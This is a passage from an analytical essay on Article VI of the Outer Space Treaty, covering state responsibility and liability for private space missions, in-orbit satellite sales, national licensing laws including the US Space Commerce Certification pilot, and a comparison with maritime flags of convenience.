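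| Schmeichel | State does not answer | State answers for poor supervision | State answers for the breach, which it has adopted |
| Bartz | State does not answer | State answers for poor supervision, but compliance with Article IX need not have been part of its task | State answers for the breach, which it has adopted |

Nelson is right about a government that backs its company, and largely right about a careless government. The readings lead to different results when the regulator is careful and the company deceives or defies it. This case matters because most breaches under a well-run licensing system should be of this kind.

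Even when the regulator was careless, the compensation owed may depend on what the state answers for. A state that answers for the company's breach owes compensation for all the loss the breach caused. A state that answers only for poor supervision can argue that part of the loss would have happened even with proper supervision. In that case, the injured state would also have to prove carelessness, although the International Court of Justice eased that burden in *Corfu Channel* by letting the injured state rely more freely on inference when the other side alone controlled the evidence.

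Nelson's arguments for convergence are not equally strong. Bartz separates authorization from conformity with the treaty, so on his reading it is unclear why a licence for a forbidden activity would be unlawful. The reason may lie in the particular prohibition. Article IV, for instance, forbids weapons tests on the Moon without limiting the ban to tests by governments. Nelson's suggestion that supervision might lead to attribution is weaker, because the ordinary test requires instructions, direction or control, and monitoring a satellite is none of these. If very close supervision did count as control, a government that wanted to avoid responsibility would have a reason to watch its companies less closely.

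### Do companies make space law?

The choice of reading could also affect who makes the rules. International custom develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, and lawyers also interpret treaties in light of later practice. M. J. Durkee, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that Article VI brings companies into this process. If a private mission is a national activity attributable to its home state, it may count as that state's practice. In her view, when a company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, and its government says nothing, the government has implicitly accepted the rule. She calls this "attributed lawmaking".

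Suppose a company announces that it may keep any ice it extracts from a lunar crater, and then extracts some. If its home state says nothing, Durkee would treat the extraction as evidence that the state considers it lawful. Other states would have to object or risk the position becoming accepted practice. The company would have chosen that position to suit its business, and its government might never have debated it.

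Stotler finds this alarming because wealthy Western companies that arrive in space early would have the most opportunities to set precedents. He thinks SpaceX's Starlink network may already have influenced what states regard as an acceptable risk in orbit. In December 2021, China complained to the UN about close approaches between Starlink satellites and its space station. The complaint also shows that other governments can contest a company's practice.

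McDonald describes the problem as a democratic deficit, since governments are supposed to represent their citizens when they make international law and companies are not. National laws on space companies are clearly state practice, and companies influence those laws by prompting governments to regulate them. Attributing companies' conduct to states would let companies contribute to state practice directly, without anyone acknowledging it. McDonald contrasts this with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, where companies can openly join and take part in technical work but cannot vote on the rules.

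Durkee's theory needs an additional step, however, because a rule that makes a state answer for a company's breach does not necessarily make the company's legal opinions the state's. A government's silence is also poor evidence of its legal view unless it knew of the company's claim and had reason to respond. The due diligence reading would weaken the theory because it does not attribute the company's acts to the state. But when Márquez Carrasco proposed that reading in her reply to Nelson, Nelson answered that it would still be unclear whether corporate acts count as state practice. A government that knowingly licenses ice mining has, after all, taken a position on whether ice mining is lawful.

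Stotler sees a further difficulty in wartime. Starlink has supplied Ukraine with satellite services that its forces use for targeting, and in 2022 a Russian diplomat told the UN that commercial satellites used in this way could become legitimate targets. If the traditional interpretation carries over into the law of armed conflict, those services might count as American acts, which would make it harder for the United States to claim neutrality. Stotler thinks both Cheng's and Schmeichel's readings are legally sound, but suggests, in large part because of this difficulty, that governments may come to prefer Schmeichel's. Limiting attribution to breaches of the space treaty would avoid the difficulty, but Cheng treated private activities as the state's own for compliance with "rules of international law" as well as the treaty.

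## Which state answers for a mission that involves several countries?

No reading of Article VI settles which state it applies to. In the example of the satellite in the wrong slot, one state had licensed the company, and no other state had a claim to it. But a satellite's operator, its owners, the rocket company, the launch site and the control room can all be in different countries.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state may be connected to a mission as the appropriate state (Article VI), a launching state (Article VII) or the state of registry, which lists the space object on its register (Article VIII). When governments built, launched and operated their own satellites, one state usually had all three roles. The treaty does not explain what happens when different states have them.

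### Who counts as a launching state

A state is a launching state if it launches an object, if it procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or its facility. When Italy launches its Vega rocket from French Guiana, Italy is a launching state alongside France. The word "facility" extends the rule to sites that a state runs outside its territory. For example, Russia manages the Baikonur cosmodrome in Kazakhstan, and in 1967 Italy launched a satellite from a platform at sea off Kenya. A state procures a launch when it pays a foreign provider to put its satellite into orbit.

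These links form at launch and last as long as the object does. Capurso compares the category to a photograph taken at launch.

Procurement causes the most trouble, because companies also buy launches but Article VII mentions only a "State Party" that procures one. Many space lawyers treat a company's purchase as a purchase by its home state. They point out that this state can regulate the company, and that victims would have another government to claim from. Some add that Article VI already makes the company's activity the state's own. Capurso argues that this reading would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure, and that victims already have a claim against the state whose territory or facility was used for the launch, except after a private launch from a private platform in international waters.

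Article VI gives less support than it seems to for the view that when a company buys a launch, its state has bought it too. Even if a company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's, it does not follow that the company's purchase does, because buying a launch is not a breach.

### How to identify the appropriate state

One candidate is the state where the company is incorporated, which fits the common view that "national activities" are those of a state's nationals. This test is easy to apply because a company's place of incorporation is normally public record. Capurso objects that Article VI refers to "non-governmental entities", whereas Article IX refers to a state's "nationals". Capurso also notes that the drafters did not keep the word "nationals" from a 1962 British proposal, but that proposal concerned states' equal rights in space, so it proves little about responsibility. A better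 objection is the practical one that a government cannot send inspectors into another country without permission, so it might have to answer for a company it could not control.

Other lawyers think the appropriate state must be a launching state. This would place responsibility and liability on the same government, and launching states could agree among themselves which of them should supervise. But the test fails when the operator works from a country that had no part in the launch.

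Capurso's own answer is the state where the operator has its mission control centre, from which engineers send commands to the satellite. His example is D-Orbit, an Italian company whose vehicle carries other firms' satellites and releases them in orbit. If Italian intelligence discovered after launch that one of the satellites contained a bomb, and D-Orbit disobeyed an order to bring the vehicle down, the police could enter the control room in Italy and the government could take over. If the control room were abroad, Italy would need another government's help, even though D-Orbit is Italian.

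National laws partly support this test. Of the nearly thirty states with licensing laws, Capurso counts twenty that require a licence for operating or controlling a space object. Japan requires one for anyone who controls a spacecraft from a facility in Japan. Other laws also apply on the basis of nationality. Stotler reports criticism that Canada's law on remote-sensing satellites could apply to a Canadian anywhere in the world.

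One problem with the control test is that responsibility would move to another state if the operator moved its main control room there or switched to a backup there. Capurso also underrates what a home state can do from a distance. It can fine the company, seize its assets at home or refuse its next licence, and Capurso accepts that such penalties may sometimes be enough.

Registration might also identify the appropriate state, since Article VIII provides that the registering state "shall retain" jurisdiction and control. Capurso infers from "retain" that registration only declares a power the state already has. Another space lawyer, Bernhard Schmidt-Tedd, thinks instead that a state gains jurisdiction by registering an object. If he is right, a state could acquire legal authority over a satellite it has no practical means of commanding.

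Bin Cheng's test is more flexible because it favours the state with the strongest legal link to the activity. This suits unusual cases, but no international body exists to decide which link is stronger when two governments disagree.

Several states may also be responsible for the same activity. According to von der Dunk, lawyers and governments now generally take a state's "national activities" to cover both what people do from its territory and what its citizens and companies do elsewhere. The term arguably also covers activities involving ships, aircraft or space objects on the state's registers. In *Outer Space Liability for Damages* (2008), Pedrazzi likewise accepts that the territorial state and the state of nationality could both be responsible. Capurso replies that Article VI mentions "the appropriate State" in the singular. But the singular appears only in the sentence on authorization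 and supervision, so several states could be responsible for an activity while one of them had to license it.

### A mission across five countries

Suppose a company incorporated in country A, with owners in country B, operates a communications satellite from a control room in country A. It hires a rocket company from country C to launch the satellite from a site in country D. All four countries are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, the Liability Convention and the Registration Convention.

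The launch and the operation of the satellite are separate activities. C must license and supervise the launch if nationality determines the appropriate state, and D must if territory does. C and D would be wise to agree on who checks what. Once the satellite separates from the rocket, A is the appropriate state under most of the tests. It must have licensed the company, must keep supervising it, and answers under Article VI for what the company does in orbit.

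B has no such duties merely because the owners live there. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that the right to exercise diplomatic protection for a company normally belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not the state of its shareholders. Ownership also gives a government less power over a foreign company than it may expect. Capurso recounts the *Fruehauf* case, in which the US Treasury ordered an American parent company to stop its French subsidiary from selling equipment for trucks bound for China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the sale, and the Treasury withdrew its order. B's position would change if the owners moved the control room there.

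D is liable for damage the satellite causes because the launch took place from its territory. C would normally be liable too because its company performed the launch, although Article VII refers to a state that launches, which could be read strictly to exclude launches by companies. A is liable if its company's purchase of the launch counts as procurement by the state. B is not a launching state on any reading. A country that suffered damage could claim from any of the launching states.

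The Registration Convention requires the launching states to choose which of them will register the satellite. That state enters it in its national registry and gives the UN the names of the launching states, the launch date and the satellite's purpose. A is the sensible choice if it accepts that it is a launching state. Otherwise C or D has to register a satellite it cannot command. Capurso thinks A could still put the satellite on its own registry under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, which is not limited to launching states, and inform the UN separately.

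Three years later the company sells the satellite to a firm in country E, which operates it from a control room there. E must now license and supervise the operation, and is responsible for it under Article VI. A no longer has a company to supervise. But the sale does not make E a launching state. C and D remain liable for the satellite, as does A if it was a launching state, although none of them can steer it. The satellite also stays on A's registry, so A legally keeps jurisdiction over a satellite controlled from E.

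Which state supervises the satellite depends on the test used, especially if the buyer pays the old operator to keep running it from state A. The table assumes that A accepted launching-state status, registered the satellite, and agreed with C and D to become the supervising state.

| Test for the appropriate state | Before the sale | After the sale, control room in E | After the sale, control room still in A |
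|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | E | E |
| Launching state | A | A | A |
| Location of mission control | A | E | A |
| Registry | A | A | A |
| Strongest link | A | E | A or E |

### Satellites that changed hands in orbit

Such sales have happened since at least the 1990s. In 1996 a Swedish buyer acquired the British television satellite Marcopolo 1, which became Sirius 1. Sweden put it on its own register and informed the UN in 1999. The European Space Agency's communications satellite Artemis passed to the British company Avanti, and the agency reported the transfer in a letter of September 2014. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which keeps the international register, lists the letter in *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2014).

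EchoStar XXIII went through a different procedure. The United States launched and registered the satellite in 2017, and it came under British supervision in 2019. The United Kingdom notified the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, a general commitment to share information about space activities. Any party to the treaty can use that article, but only a launching state can register an object under the Registration Convention.

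New Skies, a company in The Hague, took over several satellites in orbit from the international organization Intelsat. In 2003 the Dutch government told the UN that it was neither the launching state nor the state of registry for these satellites. It accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI, and jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII. So a government can accept the duty to supervise a company while declining to pay as a launching state for damage the company's satellites cause.

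Registration is less reliable than these examples suggest. A French company launched the imaging satellite SPOT-7 on an Indian rocket in 2014 and soon transferred it to Azerbaijan, and no state registered it at the time. UNOOSA (2023) counted 15,550 registrations for almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began, and listed ownership transfers among the developments that registration has to keep up with. In 2007, the General Assembly recommended that states report any change in the supervision of a satellite, including the new owner or operator. The model form in UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* now has a separate part for such reports.

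A shipowner can change a ship's flag even during a voyage if there is a real sale, as *The New Space Age* notes. Governments disagree about whether a satellite's registration can be transferred in the same way. Three gave their views in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Responses to the set of Questions provided by the Chair* (2012). Germany answered that the treaties do not permit a transfer to a state that did not take part in the launch. Belgium agreed, but thought one launching state could transfer the registration to another. The Netherlands found no rule that expressly allows or forbids transfers, and cited the Swedish registration of Sirius 1 as an example. Hermida (2003), in *Transfer of satellites in orbit*, argued that people who have doubts about sales to non-launching states overlook options that the Registration Convention and general international law leave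 open.

All three governments accepted that a state can become responsible without having launched anything. Germany held that the buyer's state is responsible under Article VI because its operator has taken over a national space activity, and insisted that the launching state remains liable. The Netherlands concluded that the buyer's state and the state of registry have "concurrent jurisdiction" over the satellite. Belgium went furthest on the state of registry, which it said has a separate duty to ensure that the use of the satellite complies with international law. In the example, A would then remain answerable after the sale for the conduct of a firm in E. Belgium thought that A and E might be able to agree that E would exercise jurisdiction and control, but that other states could still treat A as the responsible state.

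### Dividing the burden

Two states can therefore answer for the same satellite on different grounds. If the firm in E jammed another country's broadcasts in breach of the treaty, that country could claim against E under Article VI and, on Belgium's view, against A as the state of registry. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may claim against each state responsible for the same wrongful act, but cannot recover more than its total loss.

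A and E can settle the matter between themselves by agreement. The Netherlands suggested that such an agreement cover who exercises jurisdiction, whether the registration is transferred, and who reimburses whom if a claim succeeds. States could negotiate an agreement for a single sale or a framework for all sales between them. The Liability Convention already allows states that launch together to divide the cost of compensation, and a state that has paid can recover from the others. These agreements do not bind the victim, who can still claim the whole sum from a launching state.

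Capurso thinks this approach is too slow for commercial sales because each resale to another country would need another agreement with more governments. The seller's government could instead refuse to approve a sale until the buyer's government promised to reimburse it. But if the buyer's government made that promise to the seller, a private company, the seller's government might not be able to enforce it under international law.

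Capurso argues that E would be liable even without an agreement. On this view, Article VII guarantees victims at least one state to claim from, but general international law also makes a state liable for harm from activities under its control. If D paid for damage that E's operator caused, D could recover the money from E, because E would otherwise benefit from D's payment. This would tie liability more closely to control, but most writing on the subject assumes that only launching states are liable for damage by space objects, so a government in D's position would be safer with a signed agreement from E.

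Belgium suggested changing the rules so that a state whose company acquires a satellite could declare itself a launching state after the launch. That state could then register the satellite and would share liability with the original launching states. Capurso objects that the treaties fix launching-state status at the launch, which is a good reason to doubt that a state could make such a declaration today. But Belgium offered the idea for COPUOS's working group on the space treaties to consider, and governments could agree to allow it.

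## How do states license and supervise private space activities, and what do the laws miss?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to supervise private space activities, but a state still needs a domestic law to do so. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect in domestic law until Parliament passes an act implementing it. Even where the constitution makes treaties part of national law, the legislature has to decide which ministry issues permits, what an applicant must prove, and what happens to a company that flies without a permit, because Article VI doesn't specify these details.

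### The outline in resolution 68/74

The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use* (2013), usually cited as resolution 68/74, lists eight points for governments to consider when they write a space law. It grew out of several years of work in COPUOS's legal subcommittee, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

According to the resolution, a law may cover launches, re-entries, launch sites and the control of satellites in orbit. A named authority should authorize these activities under published procedures, on conditions that keep them safe, limit debris and respect the state's treaty obligations. Supervision can mean on-site inspections or a general duty to report. The state can suspend or revoke the authorization of operators who break the rules, or fine them. It should keep a registry, and it could also require insurance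 and seek to recover from the operator any compensation it has to pay abroad. Supervision should continue if a satellite's owner sells it in orbit.

The resolution recommends that a state regulate activities conducted from its territory and those of its citizens and companies elsewhere, but avoid duplicating another state's rules. This is sensible advice for the five-country mission described earlier, although the governments must still work out which of them should refrain from regulating. The resolution is not evidence of what Article VI requires, because the Assembly added that nothing in it is an authoritative interpretation of the treaties. It also includes no way to check whether a country's law is adequate or whether its regulator enforces it.

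### A comprehensive statute

Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 shows how a government can implement the treaty through licensing. British nationals and companies, wherever they operate, need a licence to launch a space object, procure a launch, operate a space object, or carry out "any activity in outer space". Doing any of these without a licence is an offence.

Under the United Kingdom's Act, the minister may grant a licence only if satisfied that the activity will not endanger public health or the safety of people or property, impair national security, or breach the country's international obligations. Because of this last condition, the minister would have to refuse a licence to a company that wanted to test a weapon on the Moon, even though the Act never mentions weapons on the Moon.

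A licence can require the operator to carry insurance, allow inspections of its equipment and documents, report the satellite's orbit, seek approval before changing that orbit, and dispose of the satellite safely at the end. If the operator breaks these conditions, the minister can order it to stop or to dispose of the satellite, and can enforce the order in court. The operator must also indemnify the government against claims for damage, although Parliament later provided for a cap. So if Britain had to compensate another country for a crashed satellite, it could recover at least part of the money from the company.

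Since 2021 the Space Industry Act 2018 has covered launches and satellite operations from British soil, with the Civil Aviation Authority as regulator. The Outer Space Act 1986 still applies to what British companies do from abroad.

The general words "any activity in outer space" allowed the UK Space Agency to license a satellite-capture mission without Parliament having to legislate for it first. In March 2021 Astroscale, a Japanese company with a British subsidiary, launched ELSA-d, a pair of spacecraft built to practise capturing a dead satellite. The subsidiary ran the licensed mission from a control centre in Oxfordshire.

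Even under a broad statute, the regulator depends on the operator. Officials can visit the control room, but they cannot inspect the satellite once it is in orbit. They also review only what a company tells them about. In 2019, the Israeli lander Beresheet carried undeclared microscopic animals to the Moon. The Act gives the minister powers to inspect but does not say how often the minister must use them, so "continuing supervision" could mean anything from live monitoring to an annual form.

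Most of the treaty's 118 parties have no law for licensing and supervising private space activities. A state with no private operators can manage without one until its first company wants to launch a satellite.

### The proposed EU Space Act

European companies face different rules in each country. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a common regulation, the EU Space Act, on the safety, resilience and environmental sustainability of space activities. The EU's treaties do not allow it to harmonize national laws under its space policy, so the Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to regulate the single market.

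The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The committee simplified the authorization procedure, reduced the burden on smaller companies and removed some environmental certification. It also proposed that certain applications count as approved if the authority misses its deadline. A company could then hold a valid licence for a mission that no official had finished reviewing, and its home state would still be responsible for that mission.

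The rules would also apply to foreign operators that sell services or data in the EU. On the day of the committee's vote, about a dozen American officials met the member states' negotiators in Brussels to object, as UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* (2026) reports. They argued that American law imposes no comparable requirements on foreign companies such as the French rocket company Arianespace. The member states were still negotiating then, and must agree on a text with the Parliament before the regulation can take effect.

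### The American patchwork

The United States has the largest private space industry but no general licence for space activities. Congress has instead legislated for one activity at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies and attaches rules on debris to those licences. The Department of Commerce licenses private remote-sensing satellites, which take pictures of the Earth.

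This works well for a communications satellite, because the company mostly does what the FCC licenses it to do. It works less well when a company's main business is something other than communications, Earth observation, or launch and re-entry. The gap has become more obvious as companies have moved beyond those activities, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026).

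| Activity | What existing licences cover | What no licence clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite servicing | Launch, radio links, debris | Approaching, gripping and moving another satellite |
| Commercial space station | Launch and re-entry of vehicles, radio links, debris | Living and manufacturing on board |
| Lunar work | Launch, radio links | Landing, driving and digging near other missions |
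| Orbital computing | Launch, radio links, debris | Running a data centre in orbit |

The closest thing to a general check is the FAA's payload review, in which the agency examines the cargo before licensing a launch. If the cargo needs no other federal permit, the agency can stop the launch on several grounds, including harm to US foreign policy interests. In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018), Laura Montgomery, a lawyer at the FAA until 2016, uses the agency's correspondence to show how it has exercised this power.

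In 1999 Intraspace proposed a nuclear-powered space tug. FAA staff could not identify any agency that would supervise it in orbit, and they drafted a letter telling the company it would not get a launch licence without a favourable review. In 2004 the FAA approved a model space habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the question of supervision. When Bigelow asked about a lunar habitat in 2014, the FAA encouraged the company to keep investing but gave no binding approval.

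In 2016 the FAA approved a lunar lander from Moon Express after consulting the State Department. It reasoned that it could meet the treaty's requirement of continuing supervision by enforcing the statements Moon Express had made in its application. But it warned that supervising other missions might require powers that only Congress could grant. Moon Express never launched the lander, so the FAA never had to enforce those statements on the Moon.

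### Does Article VI bind a company without a statute?

Montgomery thinks the FAA had no right to use Article VI in this way. Her argument depends on a distinction in American constitutional law between self-executing treaties, which courts and agencies can apply directly, and treaties that need an act of Congress first.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the state courts did not have to. The justices read the UN Charter's wording, that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, as a promise of future action by the political branches. The president could not turn that promise into domestic law on his own.

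Montgomery finds the same kind of promise in Article VI. It says private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision", so someone must later decide what counts as authorization, how often to supervise, and which activities to cover, and she argues that these are policy choices for Congress. She adds that Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1967 that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them. She concludes that because Congress has not regulated lunar habitats, the FAA cannot use Article VI to block the launch of one.

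The wording of the treaty and *Medellín* support Montgomery on this point. Goldberg's silence is weaker evidence, since nobody seems to have asked him about Article VI. Her argument is weaker on the payload review, because Congress gave the FAA that power, and a launch that put the United States in breach of a treaty could reasonably count as harming a foreign policy interest. Montgomery replies that most payloads already have an FCC licence, so the power does not apply to them, and that Congress told the FAA not to regulate activity in orbit. Refusing a launch only because nobody supervises the mission comes close to regulating activity in orbit, though the two are not quite the same.

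She also argues more broadly that the treaty lets each country decide which activities need oversight at all. Otherwise, she argues, astronauts might need federal permission to brush their teeth. She suggests that Congress might sensibly leave asteroid mining alone because it happens so far away, and she thinks Congress may already have done everything Article VI requires. She cites the lawyer James Dunstan, who suggested that only activities that could expose the state to liability need regulation.

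John Goehring replies that a state may choose how it authorizes and supervises, but not whether it does. This fits the text better, because Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exempting harmless or distant ones. The toothbrush example is not much of a problem, since a government that authorizes a crewed mission has authorized the ordinary life of its crew. Dunstan's suggestion treats Article VI as if it were about compensation, which Article VII covers. Paying for damage afterwards does not excuse a government from a duty that applied before the launch.

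Michael Listner, a space lawyer, gave a different reply in SpaceNews, arguing that "shall" creates a mandatory duty, that a ratified treaty has the same force as a federal statute, and that the United States has carried out this duty through licensing laws since 1984. His second claim assumes the point Montgomery disputes, and *Medellín* weighs against it. The third is only partly true, because the laws he cites concern launches, re-entries and launch sites, but they do show that the government has long regarded licensing as its job.

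Montgomery and Goehring can both be right, because her stronger argument is about American law and his is about international law. She says she does not analyse what the United States owes other countries. Under international law, a state cannot use a gap in its own laws to excuse a breach. If Article VI is not self-executing, an American company can work on the Moon without breaking any American law, while the United States breaches the treaty by allowing it. Congress's inaction is therefore a more serious problem than Montgomery suggests.

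The same follows on every reading of Article VI discussed earlier, including Bartz's.

### Eight years of failed plans

Members of Congress from both parties have accepted that the gap needs attention but have disagreed about which agency should fill it and how strictly. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 required the White House to recommend an oversight system. It also directed the president to promote Americans' right to recover space resources "subject to authorization and continuing supervision", but did not create a regulator. The White House reported in April 2016 that existing laws gave the government no clear way to meet its Article VI obligations for new kinds of missions.

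SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports that the Obama administration wanted to give responsibility for mission authorization to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congressional Republicans preferred Commerce, and a bill to give it that role nearly passed in 2018 but failed for unrelated reasons. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal just before a House committee was due to consider a very different bill, and both stalled.

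On 13 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335. In Section 5, he directed the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize missions that Article VI covers but that are "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". An executive order cannot create a new licensing power, so any proposal had to fit within laws Congress had already passed.

### The Space Commerce Certification

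In March, the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certificate in its *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). The office relies on its statutory duty to foster the growth of the space industry. It argues that this duty is enough to support an opt-in scheme, and it is probably right, since nobody has to take part. The same duty would be a poor basis for a compulsory licence.

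An American company would apply for a certificate for each mission. It would describe its spacecraft and plans, promise to report important changes, including a change of owner, and attest that the spacecraft is not a weapon and carries no weapons of mass destruction. Other agencies would then review the application. The State Department, for example, could suggest conditions to meet treaty obligations.

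The office would have to approve the application unless it found one of four grounds for denial:

- The company is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments.
- The mission is likely to harm national security.
- The mission is likely to put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage its foreign relations.
- The mission is likely to create unacceptable danger to space operations or the public.

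The last three apply only if no condition on the certificate could solve the problem. The decision is due within 120 days of a complete application, or 180 if agencies need more time to settle a disagreement. If cabinet secretaries cannot agree, the president decides.

An agency that objects must show that the risk is "specific and compelling", that its proposed condition would work, that the government cannot already deal with the risk in another way, and that no less restrictive measure would do. "Generalized concerns" are not enough. Officials may be able to meet this standard for satellite servicing, where there is some experience to draw on. They will find it harder when a company is the first to do something entirely new, which is the kind of mission the certificate is meant for, because evidence of specific risks usually comes from earlier missions.

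Supervision would be light, consisting mostly of periodic attestations and limited reporting. A change in the mission or credible signs that the company was breaking its promises would lead to closer review, and the office could then revoke the certificate.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (August 2026) opened the pilot phase of its mission authorization program. A certificate issued during the pilot "will have no direct legal effect", and participants still need their FAA and FCC licences. The pilot "does not create a new licensing regime", according to the National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The office favoured participants whose missions were likely to happen and important to the industry, and it planned to consider whether a clear path to approval would help a company raise money (*OSC Releases SCC "Call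 For Interest," Launches Pilot Phase*).

On 12 November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce announced four participants in its certification pilot, chosen from nearly 40 applicants. They are Cowboy Space Corporation; Portal Space Systems; Starcloud, which wants to build data centres in orbit; and SpaceMD, a subsidiary of the space company Redwire (Vanguard USA, *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot*, 2026). The office later published the first application form for public comment (Office of Space Commerce, *Space Commerce Certification*). By the start of December it had not announced any certificates.

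Reactions to the certification have been mixed. *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (Swope, 2026) warns that a scheme meant to streamline regulation may do the opposite. That could happen while companies have to go through the new process on top of the old ones. A commentary on Mondaq noted that the proposal contradicts itself by saying that the regulatory problem is too urgent to wait for rules but that companies can keep using the existing system. At a July hearing, Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, would not say whether the certificate was enough or whether Congress needed to legislate. SpacePolicyOnline doubts that the certificate is a complete solution.

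### Is a voluntary certificate "authorization"?

The best argument for the American approach is that Article VI does not prescribe any particular form of authorization. Almost every American mission needs a launch licence, a radio licence or both, so the government usually has a chance to stop it. Resolution 68/74 accepts a general reporting requirement as a form of supervision, and the certificate would provide at least that. Other regulators could also give the certificate legal force. The FCC, for instance, could waive its debris rules on condition that a company obtain a certificate and comply with it. A company that broke its promises would then be violating its radio licence, and the FCC could penalize it.

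If the agencies adopt that arrangement, the certificate could well satisfy Article VI for the companies that hold one. The pilot certificate does not go that far, because revoking it would leave a company in the same legal position as before it applied. Any real supervision during the pilot therefore has to come from the existing licences, which give the government little control over what a company does on the Moon. The FAA has the most leverage before launch, and the FCC is mainly concerned with radio use and debris.

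The larger problem is companies that never apply for a certificate. Under Article VI, private activities "shall require" authorization, and a certificate is not required if a company may lawfully go ahead without one. For companies that do so, the proposal provides only that Commerce may work with other agencies to "maintain insight" into what they are doing. Supervision requires some power to intervene as well as knowledge of the activity.

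An American company could avoid the existing checks. The FAA does not review a payload that a foreign company launches from foreign soil. In 2018 Swarm, a California start-up, launched four satellites from India after the FCC had refused permission. If an American company launched this way, used another country's radio licence and controlled its spacecraft from that country, the United States might not have authorized any part of the mission, although many lawyers would still treat it as an American national activity. A voluntary certificate cannot solve this, because a company that wanted to avoid review would not apply for one. Congress would have to make it unlawful for Americans to operate in space without permission, as the British act has done for British companies since 1989.

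## Do companies choose the most lenient state?

A company that dislikes one government's licensing rules can look for a government whose rules it prefers. Article VI allows this because most tests for the "appropriate" state depend on facts a company can choose, such as where it incorporates or puts its control room. If governments want the jobs and fees that space companies bring, each has a reason to demand a little less than its neighbours. Merchant shipping has worked this way for a century, and many shipowners have chosen lenient states.

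### Flags of convenience

On the high seas a ship is subject mainly to the laws of the state whose flag it flies, and each state decides which ships may fly its flag. In the 1920s American owners moved some passenger ships to Panama's register, partly so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed for lower taxes and cheaper crews. Trade unions came to call this a flag of convenience, meaning registration in a state the owner picks for its light regulation rather than any real connection to it. The states concerned prefer the term "open registry".

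At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the three largest ship registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Together they held about 1.1 billion of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons of carrying capacity. Greek owners have the biggest fleet, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

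Treaties on the law of the sea have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state since 1958, but they don't define it. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot refuse to recognize a ship's nationality because the link looks weak.

Coastal states found another remedy in their power over foreign ships in port, since a ship has to enter port to earn money. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Four years later European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships to common standards and detain the dangerous ones. Eight other regions have since made similar agreements, according to gCaptain's *Port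 State Control Regimes Consider Doing Away with Famous 'White, Grey and* (2017).

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions that year, a detention rate of 4.18 per cent. Inspectors also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The organization ranks flags on their results over three years, using a method set out in its *Explanatory note* (2026). The tolerated detention rate is 7 per cent. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93), where the last term is a margin for chance. The Comoros had 254 inspections, so its limit was 25 detentions, and its ships had 59. To reach the white list, a flag must fall below 7 per cent by a similar margin.

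| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, though the standard is not very strict, since Panama met it with a detention rate well above the regional average. Still, ships under a white-list flag can qualify as low-risk and face fewer inspections, so registries now have a commercial reason to keep bad ships out. Flags of convenience still exist, but port inspection has made the worst ones expensive to use.

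Port inspections do nothing about ships that stay away from the ports. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and that more ships are flying false flags. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, describes a growing "shadow fleet" that draws vessels out of mainstream registries into small and often fake ones. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the inspectors' governing committee decided in May 2026 to prepare guidance on ships with fraudulent registrations.

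### Swarm Technologies

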